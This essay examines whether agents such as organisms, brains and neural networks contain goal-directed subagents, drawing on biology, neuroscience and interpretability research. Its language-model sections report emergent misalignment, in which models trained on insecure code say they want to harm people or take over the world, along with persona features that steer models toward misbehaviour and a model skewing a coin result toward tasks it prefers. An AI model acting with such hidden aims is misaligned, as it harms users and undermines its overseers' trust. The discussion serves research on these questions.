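The critic adapts to changes in the world, while the actor adapts only to changes in the critic's estimates. The test therefore counts both as agents. The actor's goal is high estimates, and the critic's is accurate ones. Neither has the whole program's goal of getting rewards.

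Overlooking one of the agents can lead to a serious mistake. Kenton and colleagues discuss a plausible-looking model that treats the critic as the only agent, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano had raised as a problem. Since the critic aims only at accuracy, the model implies that the program isn't trying to influence its rewards, although it plainly is.

If a researcher leaves out the critic and its estimates, and models only the actions, their effects and the rewards, the test finds one agent that seeks rewards. Kenton and colleagues accept the descriptions with and without the critic as accurate, and regard the one without it as less detailed. A homuncular functionalist would expect this, since a whole with one goal can have parts with other goals. But the choice of variables can make the result misleading. If someone left the cheese out of the model of the mouse, the test would indicate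 that the mouse valued being on a particular square for its own sake.

The procedure can also miscount agents. When a person and a robot share a goal, it attributes all their decisions to a single agent, so it would also count two subagents of a mind as one if they shared a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the more basic objection that the procedure separates ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is, without defining a mechanism. Researchers can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper adds that nobody can apply the procedure in practice.

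These problems seem manageable if a researcher says beforehand what she will change and what she will count as adapting. Another researcher could reasonably choose differently, but both would then make claims that an experiment could refute.

A part can pass the test and still not be worth calling an agent. The actor passes, but "it picks the highest number on the list" already predicts everything it does. Calling the critic an agent is more useful, because someone who knows that it aims at accuracy can predict its eventual estimates after any change in the rewards without working through thousands of small adjustments.

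### Unity of purpose

Biologists describe organisms as agents when, for example, they say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she doesn't want to waste resources on it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, asks what this adds to saying that the behaviour has an evolutionary function. He answers that each trait has its own function, while a goal belongs to the whole organism, so attributing a goal to an organism assumes that its traits work together. He calls this *unity of purpose*. A person has it when her goals are reasonably consistent with one another and her actions tend to further them.

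Okasha gives two real cases where an organism's unity partly breaks down. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome with genes that prevent them from making sperm with a Y chromosome. These males have far fewer viable sperm than normal, which is bad for the fly but good for that X chromosome. In the second case, an ant infected with a parasite called the liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This lets the fluke complete its life cycle. Okasha writes that biologists who treat either insect as a fully unified agent "will not understand what they see".

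Such cases are exceptions, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes and cells. Okasha concludes that treating organisms as agents usually captures a real pattern that a list of separate functions would leave out.

His requirement applies to parts as well as wholes. If an animal's traits all serve one goal, there is little reason to divide it into parties with different goals. If they don't, each proposed party must itself be unified. The fluke is, since its other traits also help it to reproduce. But if a theorist explained one odd habit of a healthy ant by inventing a subagent that wanted the ant to have that habit, the subagent would be unified only because it did just one thing.

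Unity of purpose also doesn't show that an agent-like process is at work inside. *Portia* spiders make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to study the route before setting off. Okasha reports that experiments found no planning. The spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about whether horizontal lines are in view. All of its hunting serves one goal, even though its brain contains no planner.

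In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, Gardner (2019) criticised Okasha's book for asking how well the concept of an agent describes organisms. Gardner, an evolutionary biologist, thinks the concept's justification depends on whether it helps scientists make testable predictions. He points out that thinking in terms of agents and goals lets people easily solve some logical problems that would otherwise stump them.

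Gardner gives the example of a white blood cell that swallows a bacterium. A biologist can treat the cell as an agent or as part of the whole body's response to infection. The body's cells are genetically identical, so they have the same interests, and both views lead to the same predictions. Gardner concludes that both are valid. It also follows that dividing the body into cellular agents adds no new predictions here. A division could add some only if the parts' interests differed.

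### Genes from mothers and genes from fathers

Gardner and Okasha disagree about whether genes are good examples of agents. According to a review of Okasha's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he prefers organisms as examples because they generally have unity of purpose. Gardner thinks biologists are right to speak of the interests of genes, and cites the biologist David Haig's claim that the genes a child gets from its father "have different interests" from those it gets from its mother.

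Mammals inherit two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and usually use both copies or neither. In a small group of genes, a chemical mark made in the egg or the sperm switches one copy off. Biologists call this *genomic imprinting*. It is puzzling because it removes the useful backup that a second copy provides when the first is faulty.

Haig's *kinship theory* explains imprinting by a conflict over the mother's resources. Suppose a fetus can take extra food from its mother, which increases its own expected number of descendants by b but reduces the number that her other offspring will have by c. A gene copy that the fetus got from its mother has a 1 in 2 chance of being in each of her other offspring. A copy from its father has that chance only if the other offspring has the same father. If f is the proportion of her other offspring that do, then natural selection favours taking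 the food:

- through its effect on maternal copies, if b > c/2
- through its effect on paternal copies, if b > fc/2

The table shows what happens when b is 1 and c is 3.

| Mother's other offspring with the same father | Cost counted for maternal copies | Cost counted for paternal copies | Copies in which selection favours taking the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 | 1.5 | Neither |
| Half | 1.5 | 0.75 | Paternal only |
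| None | 1.5 | 0 | Paternal only |

The theory predicts that genes active only when they come from the father will tend to increase growth, and those active only when they come from the mother will tend to limit it. It also predicts no conflict in strictly monogamous species.

The best-known evidence comes from two mouse genes. *Igf2*, which makes a growth factor, is active when it comes from the father. *Igf2r*, which makes a receptor that removes this growth factor, is active when it comes from the mother. *Cellular Functions of Genetically Imprinted Genes in Human and Mouse* reports that deleting the active copy of *Igf2* restricts a fetus's growth, while deleting the active copy of *Igf2r* makes it grow too large. Both results are in the direction the theory predicts. According to *Imprinting as Basis for Complex Evolutionary Novelties in Eutherians*, the paternally active genes *Dlk1*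 and *Peg1* also promote growth in mouse fetuses, while the maternally active genes *H19* and *Grb10* suppress it.

A biologist who treated the fetus as a single agent could explain why it has one gene that promotes growth and another that limits it, since a driver also needs both an accelerator and a brake. But she would have no reason to expect the fetus to use the father's copy of the growth-promoting gene and the mother's copy of the growth-limiting one. The chemical marks on the DNA would explain how the other two copies are switched off, but not why those copies are switched off rather than the ones in use.

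Haig's theory has several rivals. *Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care* describes three:

- Varmuza and Mann proposed that imprinting protects females from a cancer that can develop when an unfertilised egg starts to grow. If some genes needed for growth are switched off in eggs, an egg can't develop without sperm.
- Day and Bonduriansky proposed that some genes are good for one sex and bad for the other. If a gene helps sons more than it harms daughters, selection favours switching off the copy that comes from the mother.
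- Wolf and Hager proposed that imprinting helps the traits of mothers and offspring to fit together. If an offspring uses only its mother's copy of a gene, its traits are more likely to suit hers.

The cancer theory has some experimental support. *Genomic Imprinting in Mammals* notes that unfertilised mouse eggs can produce living offspring if they come from mice that lack the stretch of DNA controlling the imprinting of *Igf2*. But the theory predicts that only a few genes essential to early embryos will be imprinted, and it doesn't easily explain why some imprinted genes affect animals after birth.

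The theory that mothers and offspring evolve to fit together is harder to distinguish from Haig's, since both concern the same family relationships. Other researchers claimed that a gene affecting how mouse mothers and pups interact supported this theory and not Haig's. Úbeda and Gardner (2015) replied in *Mother and Offspring in Conflict* that the claim was unfounded.

Comparisons between species give weaker support to Haig. According to *Epigenetics, human imprintome, and chronic diseases*, the genes that researchers have tested in chickens, platypuses and echidnas are not imprinted. These animals lay eggs, so their young have less opportunity to take extra food from the mother before birth. But the result would be the same if imprinting had arisen once, in a shared ancestor of marsupials and placental mammals about 150 million years ago. Flowering plants are stronger evidence, because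 imprinting evolved separately in them and their seeds also take food from the mother plant. Imprinting evolved separately in some insects too.

*Empirical testing of hypotheses about the evolution of genomic imprinting in mammals* calls the kinship theory the most widely accepted and best supported explanation of why imprinting evolved. But the theory doesn't explain why many genes are imprinted at ages when an animal should no longer need parental care.

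The predictions come from two inequalities and could be derived without the word "agent", just as engineers could analyse networks without the word "know". Gardner would defend the word on the grounds that thinking about interests helps biologists find the right inequalities. It also helps them identify the agents correctly. The same version of a gene can come from the father in one body and from the mother in another, so Gardner argues that the conflict must be between physical pieces of DNA and not between versions of a gene.

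These pieces of DNA are agents only in a limited sense. A gene copy doesn't change what it does when the mother takes a new mate, so by itself it fails Kenton and colleagues' test. Natural selection could change what the gene does over many generations if mating habits changed, so a lineage of gene copies passes the test as a thermostat does together with its designer. The two sets of genes also share many interests. Both do better if the animal avoids being eaten, for example, and their interests differ only where an outcome affects one parent's relatives more than the other's.

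The biologist Robert Trivers went further and suggested that each of us has "a paternal self and a maternal self", which often conflict. Okasha calls this idea interesting but speculative. The mouse results don't support it, because a fetus can grow too large without having two selves.

### Money now or money later

People often give in to a temptation that they would have refused if they had decided a month earlier. A natural explanation is that an impatient self struggles with a patient one, and a brain study seemed to find both.

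McClure, Laibson and colleagues scanned volunteers' brains for *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004). They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, reported that 14 volunteers chose between gift certificates worth $5 to $40 and could get a larger one by waiting two to six weeks.

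Some parts of the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and reward, were more active when one option was available immediately. Areas of the lateral prefrontal cortex and the posterior parietal cortex, which are associated with abstract thinking, were equally active whatever the delay. When volunteers chose the later reward, the prefrontal and parietal areas were more active relative to the limbic ones. McClure and colleagues concluded that the brain has two separate systems for valuing rewards, and that people's choices depend on the balance between them.

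The idea fits an economic model that David Laibson, one of the authors, had helped to make popular. The model values a series of rewards u₀, u₁, u₂, … in successive weeks as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where δ is slightly less than 1 and β reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate. Dividing by β doesn't change which option has the higher value, and gives

U/β = (1/β − 1)u₀ + (u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

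The first term represents a subagent who cares only about today, and the second represents a patient subagent who cares about every week almost equally. The same kind of algebra divided Maria into a salad-lover and a corrector, so this division is no evidence that the brain contains two such agents.

A single formula can also produce the change of mind. Suppose a person values an amount A, received after D days, at A/(1 + kD), where k measures how impatient the person is. The table compares this formula, with k = 0.02, to a model of two subagents with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99.

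| Choice | Two subagents: sooner | Two subagents: later | One formula: sooner | One formula: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 today or $22 in a week | 5 + 20 = 25 | 0 + 21.78 = 21.78 | 20 | 19.30 |
| $20 in four weeks or $22 in five | 0 + 19.21 = 19.21 | 0 + 20.92 = 20.92 | 12.82 | 12.94 |

Both accounts predict that the person will take the $20 today but will wait for the $22 when both rewards are at least a month away.

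The scans don't settle the matter either. In the second account, $20 today is worth 20 but $20 in four weeks is worth only 12.82, so a brain region that only registered value would be more active when money was available immediately. McClure and colleagues found this pattern in the limbic areas.

*The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (Kable and Glimcher, 2007) tested this possibility more directly. Kable and Glimcher estimated k for each of ten people from their choices, and found similar values in later sessions with the same people. They then calculated how much each delayed reward was worth to each person and compared this with brain scans. Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value of the delayed rewards. These areas overlap with McClure and colleagues' impatient system,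 but a system that responded only to immediate rewards should not track the value of later ones. A single value signal is enough to explain both sets of results in these areas.

The prefrontal and parietal areas were equally active whatever the delay. This fits a patient valuer, but it also fits a part that compares options or does calculations, so it doesn't explain what these areas do. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, a 2012 review, found no agreement about what each brain region contributes to such choices. *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices*, published in 2015, still treated competing systems and a single system as open possibilities. It cited studies of food choices in which one area, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, seems to combine how healthy a food is with how good it tastes.

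Ye and Wang (2023), in *Multivariate analysis differentiates intertemporal choices in both value and cognitive control network*, analyzed patterns of activity across many points in the brain instead of each region's average activity. The patterns in both the value and control areas differed between kinds of choice. The control areas therefore carry information about the choice, but so would a part that merely compared the options.

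*The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* (2024) describes a model with five parts. One represents the options, one retrieves relevant memories, one computes value, one compares the options, and one produces or holds back the movement. This is an ordinary division into homunculi with different jobs, none of which wants the person either to wait or to take the money now.

### Where the parts get their goals

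Genes from mothers and fathers are better candidates for subagents than the two valuing systems, mainly because a biologist can work out the genes' interests from a species' mating habits before measuring any fetus. If the genes then affect growth in the opposite direction to what she predicted, she can't change their interests to fit. McClure and colleagues, however, inferred the impatient system's goal from its response to immediate rewards, which was also their evidence that the system existed. Dennett's competing neurons have a similar weakness, since he gave no detailed account of the rewards they compete for.

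The other difference is in the predictions that come from positing subagents. Haig's theory predicts which parent's copy of a gene will promote growth, and neither a single-agent account nor a description of the chemical marks makes this prediction. The theory of two valuing systems also made a distinctive prediction, that the impatient system would be insensitive to the value of delayed rewards, but Kable and Glimcher's results count against it.

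A neuroscientist could still look for a patient subagent in the prefrontal cortex. She could stop giving people a larger reward for waiting and let them learn this through experience. If the area's activity had been pushing them to wait for the sake of the larger reward, the push should disappear, while a part that only compares options should keep comparing them. She would also need to show that suppressing the area makes people less willing to wait when waiting does bring a larger reward.

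## Have subagents been found inside trained neural networks?

Researchers have found parts of trained networks that do recognisable jobs, and settings that change how a whole network behaves. They have not yet shown that training produced a part that would adapt to pursue its own goal. The actor and the critic do adapt, but designers put both into the program.

In a car, the gearbox is a mechanism that does one job in a fixed way. Sport mode is a change in how the engine, gearbox and steering all work, not a separate part. A passenger who wants to go to the beach would be a subagent, since she would give new directions if the road were closed. From a distance, it is hard to tell whether a car that keeps turning towards the sea has a determined passenger, a driver who likes the sea, or a bent steering rod.

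### Dividing up the weights

Around 2021, some researchers applied Simon's idea of near-decomposability to neural networks, using clustering algorithms to look for separable groups of neurons. Others used weight masks, which switch off as many weights as possible without destroying a chosen ability, and treated the remaining weights as the part responsible for that ability. Both methods have trouble when one neuron or weight serves several purposes, as the neurons that hold p + q and p − q do.

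*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by dividing a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. If a weight is 5, one part might contribute 3 and another 2. Each part can spread across many neurons and layers. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered through several layers. If those weights form a single mechanism, removing it should change the network's output only when that output depends on the fact.

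Any set of weights A can be one part of the original weights W, because W = A + (W − A). Maria's salad-loving subagent came from the same algebra. So besides requiring the parts to add up to W, Braun and colleagues require each part to be as simple as possible and the network to need as few parts as possible for any one input. They tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

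*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced an intermediate version of the method. The group then divided a small language model with 67 million weights into 38,912 pieces (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). Each piece detects one pattern of activity and produces another in response. The model used about 10,000 of the pieces overall, but on average only 205 at any one position in a text.

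Bushnaq and colleagues added a fourth demand, that removing any combination of the pieces an input doesn't need must leave the output unchanged. Suppose a theorist invents one piece that adds 100 to some number in the network and another that subtracts 100. Removing both makes no difference, so neither would count as necessary under a lenient test. But removing just one ruins the output, so both count as necessary under the stricter test, and the decomposition uses more pieces than it should. This takes away much of a theorist's freedom in dividing Maria.

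The model's decomposition only partly meets this demand. Nobody can try every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues had an algorithm search for the most damaging one. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the damaged model's was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, and the damaged model's predictions were useless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every such attack, but they accept that theirs is "clearly not at all robust" to the longer searches. When they kept only the pieces that the method rated as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 percent of its training.

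The pieces the method found are mechanisms. One responds to certain verbs such as "is", and together with another piece it detects "it" followed by such a verb. This rule already predicts what the piece does, so crediting the piece with a goal adds nothing. In Dennett's terms, the pieces are an army of about 10,000 idiots, of which the model uses roughly 200 at a time. A larger group of pieces working together could still be a subagent. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping pieces but seldom used it, because they could usually interpret each piece alone.

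### One network with two destinations

Networks that act in an environment are a better place to look for goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right five-by-five corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right corner instead.

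The paper concludes that the network pursues several goals. It also identifies channels (grids of activations that cover the maze like a map) that track where the cheese is. These channels are therefore real parts of the network, unlike Maria's salad-lover.

However, keeping track of something is different from wanting it. A driver looking for both a petrol station and a café keeps track of both, but is still one driver. Similarly, the network might have a single mechanism for choosing routes that takes both the cheese and the corner into account. Two separate route-finders would be evidence for two subagents if each found a new way to its own destination when an experimenter blocked the old one. The cheese channels are a mechanism for tracking where one of the network's destinations is.

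### A planner made of parts that don't plan

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. One type of network plays Sokoban well even though its designers gave it no explicit model of the game. It also solves more puzzles when it has extra computing time before its first move, which suggests that it plans.

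In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for plans, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's activations. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that read only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed much of the answer.

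The predicted pushes joined into routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the network started to form an obvious route, detected that it was blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could also steer the player by changing the network's representation of the plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. It makes a plan roughly as follows:

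1. Activations appear next to the boxes, the targets and the player, marking the beginnings and ends of possible routes.
2. Fixed patterns of weights extend these routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps.
4. Where two routes conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.
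5. Other channels work out the next move from the plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what some channels had stored from earlier moves.

| Channels erased | Drop in the share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 that hold routes | 57.6% |
| 37 of those 59, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 that don't hold routes | 10.5% |

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the player choose a different move by editing the channels that hold the boxes' routes, and succeeded 86 percent of the time. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but it could solve a forty-by-forty puzzle when they made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. Four other networks, trained from different starting points, contained similar mechanisms. The account is still incomplete because they couldn't interpret 21 of the network's 96 channels.

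This is a good example of homuncular functionalism because none of the five steps requires a planner. Saying only that the network contains a planner would be a poor explanation of how it plans. Unlike the competing neurons that Dennett imagined, the conflicting routes can't change their tactics in order to win. Describing the network as one agent that wants the boxes on the targets doesn't require subagents either.

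The planner probably wouldn't pass the adaptation test on its own. The route-extending weights encode where each push sends a box. If an experimenter changed the game so that each push moved a box two squares, the network would presumably keep planning for one-square pushes until she retrained it. Like McCarthy's thermostat, the planner is an agent in this sense only together with the process that produced it.

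### Is a persona a part of a language model?

Language models offer more tempting candidates for subagents, because they can talk as though they were different people. Developers first train a model to predict text by all kinds of authors, then train it further to answer users helpfully. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that the first stage teaches the model to simulate many characters, or *personas*, and that the second selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their view, we can predict how training on an answer will affect the model by asking what sort of character would give that answer.

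Asking what kind of character would produce the training data helps explain *emergent misalignment*. When researchers trained language models to write code with security flaws, the models also began to say that they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. The effect disappears if the user's messages in the training data ask for insecure code, presumably because a helpful character would also comply. Learning only a habit of writing bad code would not explain either result.

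Crediting the model with a character is useful, but the character might not be a part of the model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control character traits and compares them loosely to parts of the brain. A persona vector lists how much to raise or lower each activation, and researchers can *steer* the model by adding the vector to its activations while it runs.

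*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a pattern of this kind in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activity down into thousands of patterns called features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature they called the "toxic persona" was the most effective at making the original model misbehave when they strengthened it. In the text the model first learned from, this feature responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations with users, it responded to prompts that tried to give the assistant a different character.

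*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extended the search to several openly available models. Strengthening a candidate feature caused broad misbehaviour in 20 percent of cases. The most powerful feature, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, whereas harmful training never produced more than 35 percent. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B each caused a different form of misalignment.

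As with the parasite features, a feature that causes misbehaviour when an experimenter strengthens it may not be the one through which harmful training causes misbehaviour. In the 2026 study, the features whose activity had changed most during harmful training were no better than others at causing misbehaviour. Removing a feature's activity from a misaligned model gives stronger evidence if the model then behaves better. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that two research groups have found such an improvement.

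These experiments suggest that a persona vector is a switch that turns on a persona, not the persona itself. Beckmann and Butlin point out that steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. This makes sense if the vector determines which of the model's later processes run.

Several findings suggest that a persona is a mode of the whole model. The first comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which asked three language models to play 275 roles, including editor and jester, and recorded their average activity in each. According to Beckmann and Butlin, 70 percent of the variation between roles can be captured with four numbers in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. One might expect the patterns to differ in many more ways if every role had its own machinery. The most important number measures how much the model is behaving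 like an ordinary assistant, with teachers and librarians at one end and ghosts and demons at the other.

Beckmann and Butlin describe another study, which found a pattern of activity that represents how much a model likes a task. In the ordinary Assistant, this pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but in the evil persona it is strong for phishing. The two personas thus seem to share a mechanism for representing preferences, even though their preferences differ. Beckmann and Butlin note that such sharing would let a model of limited size play more characters.

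Beckmann and Butlin's own experiments give a further reason to doubt that a persona is a process running continuously inside the model. They used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B gradually comes to talk as if it were conscious. While the model reads the user's messages, its position on the assistant scale hardly depends on which persona it has been playing. They suggest that the model then uses the scale to represent the user.

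The model recovers its persona partly from stored activity. Language models keep a record of their activity at earlier words and use it to produce new ones. Beckmann and Butlin shifted this record about 15 percent towards the Assistant persona, only at the model's own earlier words, and left the text unchanged. They asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it.

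Beckmann and Butlin nevertheless think that a persona might count as a mind. On one view they take seriously, the mind is the set of mechanisms that contribute to behaviour when the persona is active. If personas share most of these mechanisms, their minds would largely overlap. Alternatively, there may be a single mind whose personality changes. After an iron rod passed through Phineas Gage's brain, people who knew him said that he was "no longer Gage", but most of us would say that one man had changed. Beckmann and Butlin think this second view is coherent but that we don't have to accept it.

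A model in an evil persona may well adapt its behaviour to its goals, but this would show only that the whole model can be an agent in that mode. Two personas would be better candidates for subagents if both were active at once and each adjusted to what the other did. The closest evidence for this is that some personas are stable. It takes a good deal of conversation to move a model away from the Assistant persona, and one study found it hard to bring a model back from the evil persona. But stability doesn't show that a persona has the goal of staying active, since even a marble at the bottom of a bowl resists being pushed out.

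A mathematical formula for a model's output can't show whether the network contains subagents either. *R²A* (2026) writes the probability of a response as an average over possible personas, weighted by how likely the model is to select each one, but notes that selecting a persona and acting it out need not be separate modules. Luigi and Waluigi likewise need not be separate modules inside the network.

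### Is there anyone behind the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues also ask whether a model could have goals that belong to no persona. On one extreme view, the model is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and can take it off. Researchers call this creature a shoggoth, after a monster from horror fiction. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

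They also describe an intermediate possibility that would interest a homuncular functionalist. A model trained to keep users talking might learn a simple routine that chooses whichever persona the current user finds most engaging. The whole system would then behave as if it had the goal of keeping users engaged, even if no persona had that goal. The routine could be much stupider than the personas it chose between.

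Most of what models write outside conversations counts against the shoggoth hypothesis, that a creature with its own aims lies behind the assistant character. Such a creature would have an opportunity to show its aims when the usual chat formatting is missing. But when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem without that formatting, it treated the request as a line in a computer file and continued the file.

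One experiment is harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to give the Assistant a harmless problem about dice if a coin lands heads, and to ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, some with the sides of the coin swapped, the model systematically favoured the side that led to the task it preferred. The version of the model without assistant training usually gave each side about an even chance.

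The model was writing the user's words here, so the result doesn't look like the Assistant simply speaking in character. One explanation is that something in the model steers towards tasks it prefers. Another is that assistant training taught the model to expect conversations in which the Assistant gets pleasant tasks. Marks and colleagues think their observations give little evidence either way.

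An experimenter could learn more by adding to the prompt that the user will set the dice problem whatever the coin shows. If the model still favoured heads, it would not be doing so to influence which task came next, and a simple association between "heads" and the pleasant task would be a better explanation. If the preference disappeared, both of the original explanations would remain possible. The experimenter would then have to look inside the model for whatever produced the preference, and check whether it also influenced other choices that affected the Assistant's tasks.

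### Arguments inside a chain of thought

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often reads like a debate. A model may propose a solution, object to it with "Wait, that can't be right", and try something else. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models reason better because they simulate a group of people with different personalities and expertise.

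Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models from the same families. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to identify signs of conversation in the text. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than the ordinary model's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. They also used Gemini to count the voices, and it counted five in the reasoning about one chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker and an expert at spotting analogies.

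To validate the judge, Kim and colleagues tested it on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely followed the true numbers, and when there were two speakers it assigned 82 percent of the words to the right one. This shows that the judge can distinguish voices when a text has several speakers. But finding several voices in a text doesn't show that it had several speakers, because one author can write them all, as Plato did in his dialogues.

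Kim and colleagues then intervened on a feature in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. The feature responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 of these puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

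The effect is large, but a single thinker could also produce it. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results almost six more times per puzzle. Someone who says "Oh!" and rechecks her sum may catch a mistake without help from a subagent. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar strategies account for only part of the improvement. Their statistical model leaves the rest unexplained, so it need not come from separate agents.

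The training experiments show that a conversational style can be useful. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, for correct answers and proper formatting but never for conversation. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 percent, and its output contained more self-directed questions and more disagreement. By step 120, the output included the word "we", and the judge identified two distinct personalities in it.

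Kim and colleagues also prepared some models with written dialogues and others with monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps of further training, the Qwen model prepared on dialogues had reached 38 percent accuracy, and the one prepared on monologues had reached 28 percent. The gap was wider for Llama-3.2-3B. After 150 steps, the dialogue version had reached 40 percent and the monologue version about 18 percent. However, a Qwen model that had seen neither kind of text eventually caught up with the one prepared on dialogues.

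The same network produces all the voices' text, one word at a time, but the voices could still depend on different parts of it. An experimenter could look for activity that is present when the sceptical checker "speaks" and absent when the others do. If suppressing that activity removed the checker's objections but left the other voices unchanged, the checker would have a mechanism of its own. To show that this mechanism was a subagent, the experimenter would also have to show that it found new ways to get errors corrected when the old ones stopped working. Kim and colleagues report no such test, and they leave open whether the model contains a simulated group or is a single mind that simulates one. Their evidence supports the view that the whole model reasons by writing as if several people were talking.

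### Why training might produce subagents

Some theorists expect subagents to develop because they would help a network do its task, and one argument is that they could help it act faster. An animal that meets a predator may have to prepare to fight or flee before it knows how strong the predator is. If each response takes a lot of planning, the animal could save time by preparing both plans at once and choosing between them when it learns the predator's strength. A network might likewise develop two planners if it received a crucial fact only at the last moment.

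The Sokoban network extends many routes at the same time, but it applies the same weights at every square, so it uses one planning method in many places. Its designers imposed this sharing, which makes the network a poor test of what training would produce on its own. A better test would withhold the crucial fact until a network's last layer, then look for complete plans for both possibilities in the earlier layers.

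Another argument is that training finds small mechanisms more easily than large ones. If a task divides into independent pieces, training might therefore produce several small mechanisms even when one large mechanism would also work. Suppose a network has to find the median of two groups of numbers combined, such as 1, 2, 3 and 11, 12, 13. One part can find the largest number in the low group and another the smallest in the high group. The median is halfway between 3 and 11, which is 7. If the groups overlap, this shortcut fails and the parts must compare numbers across groups. Training should therefore produce a clearer division when the groups are far apart.

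The system that learned to identify letters and their locations supports this argument, since its smaller networks took on different tasks without anyone assigning them. But a network that specializes in a task need not have a goal. The argument applies to subagents only if the environment keeps changing which goal matters, for example from finding food to avoiding predators, and each goal needs quite different machinery.

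If different goals can use the same planner, that planner would take less room in a network than a separate planner for each goal. Marks and colleagues similarly expect training to reuse a model's ability to simulate characters, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals.

Another argument for subagents is that predicting a group of people may require representing what each person wants and how they will respond to one another. Language models learn from the writing of a great many people, so training should favor such representations. The best support for this argument comes from the persona research, because the toxic persona feature responds to characters in ordinary text and also changes the model's own behavior. However, the evidence that personas share mechanisms suggests that the model represents many agents by changing the settings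 of one system.

Conflict could also be useful in itself. A part that looks for mistakes can improve the work of one that proposes solutions, and programmers already build systems this way. The improvement in Kim and colleagues' dialogue-trained models fits this idea, but the models could get the same benefit by alternating between the two roles.

Even an agent without separate parts might seem divided. Nobody can hold a complete future in mind, so people tend to judge a plan by whichever aspect they are thinking about. A man may want to go to a party when he thinks about his friends, but not when he thinks about the journey. The same evaluation process could produce both reactions, even though it would be natural to attribute them to a sociable self and a lazy self.

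An experimenter could test whether two goals share a planner by training a network to pursue them in different situations and then removing the machinery it uses to plan for one of them. If the network could no longer plan for the other goal either, the two goals would share a planner. If it still pursued the other goal and found new routes when the experimenter blocked the old ones, that would be good evidence that the remaining machinery was an agent in its own right.
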